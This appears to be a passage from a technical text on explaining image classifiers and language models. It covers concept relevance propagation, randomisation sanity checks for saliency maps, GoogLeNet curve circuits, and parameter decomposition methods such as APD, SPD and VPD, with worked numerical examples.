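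To show what a unit detects, Achtibat and colleagues select the photographs in which it received the most relevance and crop them to the relevant parts. They prefer this to selecting by activation because a photograph can activate a unit strongly even when the network doesn't use that unit for its prediction.

For the Northern Flicker, the most relevant units in one intermediate layer included one for red spots, one for black eyes and two for dots. The example images for the red unit were all red, which suggests that the colour of the stripe mattered. CRP also ranked the dots on the bird's torso as the most relevant feature, although the ordinary heatmap was brightest on the head. A texture that covers a large area can contribute more in total than a small bright spot. The researchers named the units by interpreting the example images, so the names are less certain than the locations.

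#### Active units that don't count

In a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found four units that all respond to buttons or keys. A photograph of a remote control activated all four, but the two units for round buttons had positive relevance, the unit for computer keys had negative relevance, and the fourth, unit 446, had none. For a laptop, the signs for round buttons and computer keys were nearly reversed. Unit 446 mattered for typewriter keyboards. Someone who looked only at the activations would have concluded that the four units were interchangeable.

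This is an attribution rather than an experiment, and it depends on LRP's rules. When Siegel and colleagues tested LRP on brain scans, changing only those rules moved the highlights. Setting unit 446 to zero would show directly whether it affects the score for "remote control".

Achtibat and colleagues ran such an experiment on a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. They set the 20 most relevant units in the watermark's area to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without those units. One of them, unit 361, also responded to watermarks in photographs of mops, screws and can openers. The network used the same unit to detect the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Deleting it to remove the shortcut could therefore make the network worse at recognising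 those two classes, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting each affected class separately.

#### Whether people draw the right conclusions

In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, only one of which used a black border around the image as a clue. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the network. A separate group of 25 people evaluated each explanation method.

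| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so Grad-CAM was of little help when the border didn't matter. The group using integrated gradients did worst but was the most confident, while participants rated CRP as the least clear method. Because the participants knew which artefact to look for, the study shows that CRP helps people check a suspicion, but not that it would help them discover an unknown shortcut.

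#### Following a unit back through the layers

CRP can also show which earlier units supplied the evidence for a later one. Achtibat and colleagues traced this evidence in a VGG-16 for a photograph of a bird, a bee-eater. They began with unit 102 in the last convolutional layer, whose example images show animals on branches. They passed the relevance from this unit alone back one layer, added it up for each unit there, and kept the two units with the largest totals. They then repeated the step for the layer before.

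Some of the units they found in these two layers responded to the branch, and their example images showed horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces. The others responded to the plumage, and their example images showed colourful feathers and threads. Unit 102 therefore combined evidence for a branch with evidence for feathers. A heatmap of unit 102 alone would have marked only the bird and its perch.

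This path applies only to this photograph. Achtibat and colleagues point out that other paths through the network could activate the same unit. For a squirrel on a branch, for example, the evidence might come from units that respond to fur, even though the weights between the layers would be the same.

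## What a map leaves out about the parameters, and methods that explain them

A network's parameters determine every activation and gradient in a class activation map, but the map may not show what any of those parameters does.

### Testing whether a map depends on the parameters

Some popular heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a heatmap that explains what the trained network learned should change.

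"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises a network's parameters in two ways. The cascading test starts with the layer that computes the class scores and works back towards the image until no trained parameters are left. The independent test randomises one layer and keeps the others. The paper's main network is an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which it randomises in 17 steps. It also tests smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. It compares maps by the rank correlation of their pixel values, with and without signs, and by two measures of visual similarity.

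Grad-CAM maps and maps of the plain gradient both changed. Guided Backpropagation, which passes gradients back to the pixels but sets negative ones to zero at every ReLU, failed the test. Its sharp, detailed pictures showed no change, however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a picture by a Grad-CAM map, failed too. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same picture with trained weights as with completely random ones.

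Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated that the maps were similar. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the parameters, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The gradient maps for new images changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned no connection between digits and labels.

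A random network can produce a recognisable outline because convolution itself responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the ReLU units around it are active. In a uniform area, these units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, the units are in different states, so the gradients vary from pixel to pixel.

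The effect also appears in one dimension, with an arbitrary filter such as (2, −1, −0.5) that nobody trained to find edges. Suppose a long row of pixels has the value 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The gradient is 0.5 everywhere except at the four pixels around the boundary, where it is −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 1.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the outline even clearer. In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product shows the digit's shape even if the gradients are random.

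Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the top layer follows almost directly from its formula. In the earlier toy network, the weights 2 and −1 gave the map 16, −2, −4, −2. Swapping the weights changes the map to −8, 4, 8, 4 and moves the highlight from the top left to the other three positions.

One measure, structural similarity, did not support this conclusion. It compares small windows of two pictures, and it was as high for Grad-CAM as for the two methods that failed. The measure may not suit smooth maps, because the windows were only 5 pixels wide and an enlarged Grad-CAM map varies little over that distance.

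### What passing the test proves

Passing this test shows that a map depends on the parameters, but not that it highlights the right areas. Flipping every Grad-CAM map from left to right would not change the correlation between the trained network's map and the random network's map, so the flipped maps would also pass, even though they would highlight the wrong side of most photographs. Grad-CAM itself passes, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlighted areas that could not affect the class score.

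Researchers sometimes read more into the test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between the maps of a vision transformer called HiT before and after randomisation, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The flipped maps would support the same conclusion.

Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because two networks can produce the same map for different reasons. A trained network may highlight a bird because it has learned to recognise birds, and a random one because the bird has the strongest edges in the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. To address this, it uses tasks where each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. In one task, one network learned to name a shape and another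 to name a digit, while a third had random parameters. The trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from the random network's.

Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so the original test doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation ignores the parameters in every situation. The original test is still a good reason not to use the method for debugging on ordinary photographs, where users may be unable to tell a trained network's picture from that of a network with random parameters.

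The order of randomisation is a further problem. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that start from the top layers. While only those layers are random, the activations below them do not change. Suppose two feature maps have activations of 10 and 1, and each is given a new random weight from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The first feature map makes the larger contribution in absolute value in about 94% of draws. A map that faithfully shows the sizes of the contributions would therefore look much the same before and after randomisation, and so would score badly on the test.

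A method that drew a new random pattern each time would also pass the test easily, because its maps would have a similarity of about zero, but it would explain nothing. Anna Hedström and colleagues later proposed two changes to the test. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity increases, rather than its similarity to the original map. Both changes make comparisons between methods fairer, but the test still measures only whether the map changes with the parameters.

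### Different parameters behind the same map

Two networks can have the same map for one image and behave differently on another. The table below compares three small networks, each with two inputs and one output.

| Input | max(0, x_1) | max(0, x_1 + 5x_2) | max(0, x_1) + max(0, 5x_2 − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 8 | 6 |

For the input (3, 0), all three networks output 3, and the gradient times the input gives each the map (3, 0). The second network's weight of 5 does not affect the map because it multiplies an input of zero. When x_2 is 1, the outputs differ.

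The plain gradient can distinguish the first two networks, since it is (1, 0) for one and (1, 5) for the other, but not the first from the third. At (3, 0), the third network's second term is switched off and contributes nothing to the output or the gradient. No map that uses only the activations and gradients at this input can reveal that term.

A heatmap for a single image can miss a shortcut that the network has learned. In the network that Achtibat and colleagues studied, a watermark contributed to the prediction "safe". A heatmap for a photograph of a safe without a watermark may show no sign of this, because the units that detect watermarks have nothing to respond to. The weights leading out of those units remain in the network and will affect the score for the next picture that has a watermark.

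A Grad-CAM map of ResNet-50's last layer has 49 values, while the network has about 25.6 million parameters, or more than 500,000 for each value in the map. Maps for other images and classes would supply more values, but even all possible maps couldn't determine the parameters exactly, because swapping two filters in an early layer, together with the weights leading out of them, doesn't change any output. Unlike the ambiguity in the table, this one is harmless, because the two networks compute the same thing.

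Juyeon Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks can be made to give very different Grad-CAM maps even when their predictions are nearly the same.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

One can look at a network's weights to find out what it would do with other images. Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss and colleagues did this for parts of GoogLeNet in articles from 2020 and 2021. They call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit.

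In a convolutional layer, the weights from one feature map to another form a small grid, say 3 by 3. A positive weight means that the earlier feature, at that position, raises the later unit's activation, and a negative weight means that the feature lowers it. In the first layer, one can view the grids as small coloured pictures. In later layers, one can't interpret a weight without knowing what the units at both ends respond to, so Voss and colleagues show the grids next to images made by feature visualisation. When two units connect only through a layer in between, the researchers multiply the weights along each route and add the products, which ignores any ReLU on the way.

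The best-known example is a family of about ten curve detectors, each responding to curves in one orientation. Cammarata and colleagues traced the weights that produce them. The first layer has filters for edges and fine stripes. Later layers combine these into detectors for short lines, then for longer lines and slight curves, and finally for full curves. A curve detector has positive weights from detectors for lines along its curve, and negative weights from detectors for curves that bend the other way. The detectors for other orientations have a similar pattern of weights, but rotated.

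An invented unit for an arch shows how this works. It receives input from three line detectors at three positions, with these weights:

| Line detector | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Horizontal line | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Falling line | −2 | 0 | 2 |

An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right, so the unit's activation is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A straight horizontal line gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. A bowl, which falls on the left and rises on the right, gives −2 + 2 − 2 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

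In a photograph of an arch, only the three weights of 2 affect the unit's activation, and a heatmap of the unit marks the arch. The negative weights explain why the unit doesn't respond to straight lines or bowls, but the heatmap can't show them because nothing in the photograph activates the detectors they apply to.

To test their account, Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and rotated them, and each detector's activation fell as the curve turned away from the detector's preferred orientation. They also sorted hundreds of photographs by hand, including some that activated a detector only weakly, so they did not judge a unit by its strongest responses alone.

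In their most demanding test, they set the weights by hand, without any training, for the whole chain from the first filters to the curve detectors. The resulting units responded to curves much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence that the account describes a working way to detect curves, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced units that respond to something else. It is weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else with the same weights, since a simple copy can leave out details that matter on some photographs.

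The main drawback is the work involved. These articles explain about ten units in detail, while a single late layer can have more than a thousand. Curves are also unusually easy to study because researchers can draw them, rotate them and agree on what they are, whereas a later unit may respond to something that has no name. Researchers interpret each weight using the names of the two units it connects, so one wrong name affects the interpretation of many weights.

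Single units may also not be the right parts to describe. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a unit-by-unit description of a network can be perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Such a description splits up a task when several units share it, and mixes tasks together when one unit takes part in several.

### Splitting the parameters into components

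Braun and colleagues try to find the parts automatically, by splitting the parameters themselves. They write all the weights of a network as one long list, θ, and look for components P_c of the same length that add up to it:

θ = Σ_c P_c

Each component assigns a number to every weight in the network, so it can span several units and layers. The method aims to find components such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. It splits up the network's parameters, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up the activations those parameters compute.

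A small network shows what such components look like. It has to pass three features through two hidden units and recover them on the other side:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature. The columns, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), point to the corners of a triangle. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped. If only the second feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the values before ReLU are about −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the input.

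For this input, the network needs only the second column of W, since setting the other two to zero gives the same output. The natural components are therefore the three columns, each with zeros in place of the others. Standard matrix decompositions, such as singular value decomposition, can't find these three components because they split a two-row matrix into at most two. If the first two features both have a value of 1, the network returns only 0.5 for each, so it works well only when features rarely occur together.

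The method that Braun and colleagues propose, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learns the components in repeated steps:

1. Run the original network on an input x.
2. Use the gradients of the output with respect to the weights to estimate how much each component matters for x.
3. Add up only the k most important components, and run the network again with this sum, κ(x), as its parameters.
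4. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs with θ and with κ(x). The simplicity loss favours components that do one simple thing:

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l,m |λ_c,l,m|^p

Here s_c(x) is 1 for the components used in step 3 and 0 for the others, p lies between 0 and 1, and λ_c,l,m is the m-th singular value of component c in layer l. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value has rank one, so it responds to a single pattern in the incoming activations and writes a single pattern to the outgoing ones. Each further nonzero value adds another pair of patterns, so the loss favours components with few pairs in few layers.

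Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks simple enough that they could work out the right components in advance. For a version of the network above with 5 features and 2 hidden units, APD found the five columns. Their directions were almost exactly right, but they were about 10% too short.

In a harder test, a network had to compute x_i + max(0, x_i) for 100 inputs with only 50 hidden units, so each unit took part in several calculations. APD found a component for each of the 100 calculations. The researchers then switched off a random half of the components. The output hardly changed if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but switching those off caused large errors. Some components also did part of a second calculation. APD still worked when the 50 units were spread over two layers, though more of the components mixed calculations in this way.

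APD needs too much memory for realistic networks, because each component is as large as the whole network. For ResNet-50, 1,000 components would mean storing 25.6 billion numbers. APD also requires choosing k, the number of components to use, and nobody knows a good value in advance for a real network. The importance estimates in step 2 rely on gradients, so they can fail when a unit is saturated, just as a heatmap can.

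### Removing components at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replace the gradients with experiments. Their method, SPD, splits the weight matrix W of each layer into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the pattern V_c and writes the pattern U_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. They take far less memory than APD's components, but each lies in a single layer, so finding larger mechanisms requires grouping them afterwards.

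For each input, small additional networks predict the causal importance g_c of every subcomponent, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0.2 keeps between 20% and 100% of its strength. If the predictions are right, the output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are.

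Training combines four losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared differences between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |
| Stochastic reconstruction | A change in the output when all layers have random multipliers |
| Layerwise reconstruction | A change in the output when only one layer has random multipliers |
| Importance minimality | High importance, measured by the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents |

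Two features that contribute +5 and −5 to the score cancel out, and a heatmap hides this. Removing both wouldn't change the score, so a method that removes all the unimportant parts together might discard both. With random partial removal, SPD also removes one without the other. That changes the score by 5, so SPD must rate both as important.

SPD did better than APD on the same toy networks. The table shows how well the components match the true columns of W. A direction of 1 means they point exactly the right way, and a length of 1 means they have the right size.

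| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues then added a layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the new layer, and left the rest close to zero. APD failed on this network.

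These tests show that the methods can recover a known answer, which tests of heatmaps on ordinary photographs cannot show. But the networks have at most a few hundred inputs and hidden units that matter, and their designers knew what to look for.

### From toy networks to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presented the first decomposition of a complete language model, a small transformer that predicts the next word or word fragment (token) in a text. It used a new version of the method, called VPD, to decompose about 28 million weights. ResNet-50 has slightly fewer in total, so size alone no longer rules out decomposing a standard image classifier.

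VPD adds a stricter test to SPD's random removals. It searches for the most damaging combination of removals that the importance values allow, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. Another new loss penalises subcomponents that are important too often. This is meant to put unrelated tasks in different subcomponents, since the researchers had seen some subcomponents do two different jobs.

They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these were important at any one position in a text. The next table shows how well the network predicts text when it keeps only some subcomponents. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that would be enough to reach the same loss.

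| Parameters used | Prediction loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important subcomponents, the network predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training (last column), even though the losses look close together. Much of what the original learned later must lie in subcomponents that the method treats as unimportant, or in interactions with them.

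After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 (0 means identical predictions). After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Removing only parts that the method rates as unimportant can therefore drastically change the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such removals isn't desirable, because the damaging combinations are extremely rare and a description that covered them all would be very long. They still expect that much more resistance is possible.

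The subcomponents helped the researchers find out how the network works. Like many transformers, it has an attention layer that attends to the preceding token. Attention layers consist of parallel parts called heads, and researchers usually study one head at a time. In this network, however, a pair of subcomponents spread over several heads seemed to produce this behaviour. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix had little effect. The researchers also changed which emoticons the network predicts by editing a single subcomponent, an edit they could not have worked out from a heatmap.

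In a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. The results above support trying it on larger models, but not yet relying on it to identify what is unimportant.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model. They decompose the activations and weights together, and tie each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. Training uses a local signal at the weight matrix under study. Tying the components to features helps to choose between possible decompositions, but it also makes the components depend on those features. If the features merge two properties, as the "red square" feature did in the sparse autoencoder example, the components may too.

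#### What this could mean for image classifiers

Work on images hasn't gone as far. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes CODEC, which looks for recurring patterns in what hidden units contribute to an output. In both CNNs and a standard vision transformer, fewer units had sizeable contributions than had sizeable activations, and changing the network along the contribution patterns was more effective than using patterns in the activations. CODEC goes beyond adding all contributions into one map, but its patterns still describe what units contribute on particular images, not which weights produce those contributions.

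In principle, parameter decomposition also suits CNNs. One can write the filters of a convolutional layer as the rows of a matrix and split it into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent would detect one pattern in a small patch and contribute to one combination of feature maps. VPD computes a separate importance for each position in a text, and an image version could do so for each position in the grid. Each subcomponent would then have its own heatmap, linked to a specific part of the weights. It remains an open question whether these subcomponents would be easier to understand than ordinary filters.

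### Labels and the choice of decomposition

Parameter decomposition finds a network's parts without the list of concepts that Network Dissection needs, and without anyone following the weights by hand. Explaining what a part does still takes interpretation. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label VPD's subcomponents, and its labels for two of them left out that they tend to respond to tokens near the start of a text, whatever those tokens are. They also gave a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. By this test, the subcomponents were about as coherent as the features of comparable activation-based methods, provided that importance values below 0.1 were ignored.

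A deeper difficulty is that many sets of components add up to the same weights. Take a layer that passes on two inputs unchanged. Its weights are the 2 by 2 grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one can split it in two ways:

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| Split B | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) |

Both splits are exact, and all four components have rank one. For the input (3, 0), split A needs only its first component, while split B needs both. For the input (3, 3), split B needs only one component, while split A needs both. The better split therefore depends on the inputs, so the same weights can have different components for a network's training images and for images of another kind. If most inputs use both directions at once, neither split reduces the number of components needed, and the two pieces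 are best seen as one component.

This question arose with the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units. APD split its output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that they form a single component. They consider APD's result a mistake caused by a bad choice of k, and point out that SPD matches the original calculations more closely. But they say they hadn't known at first which result to expect. SPD also produced something like APD's result, though with larger errors in the output, when they gave too much weight to keeping importance low.

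Features that can replace each other cause another ambiguity. In the earlier example f(a, b) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) with a = b = 2, the output stays at 1 if either feature is kept at half strength, whatever happens to the other. If a and b come from two separate subcomponents, a penalty on the sum of their importance values doesn't determine which of them counts as important.

The random starting values of the training can also matter. SPD's results for toy networks with several layers varied with them, and the researchers suspect that some were unlucky. For VPD, they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main run. Between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time, whereas the activation-based methods used more features whenever more were available. This suggests that VPD doesn't keep splitting the network into finer parts, but two runs could still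 find different subcomponents, even if the number is the same.
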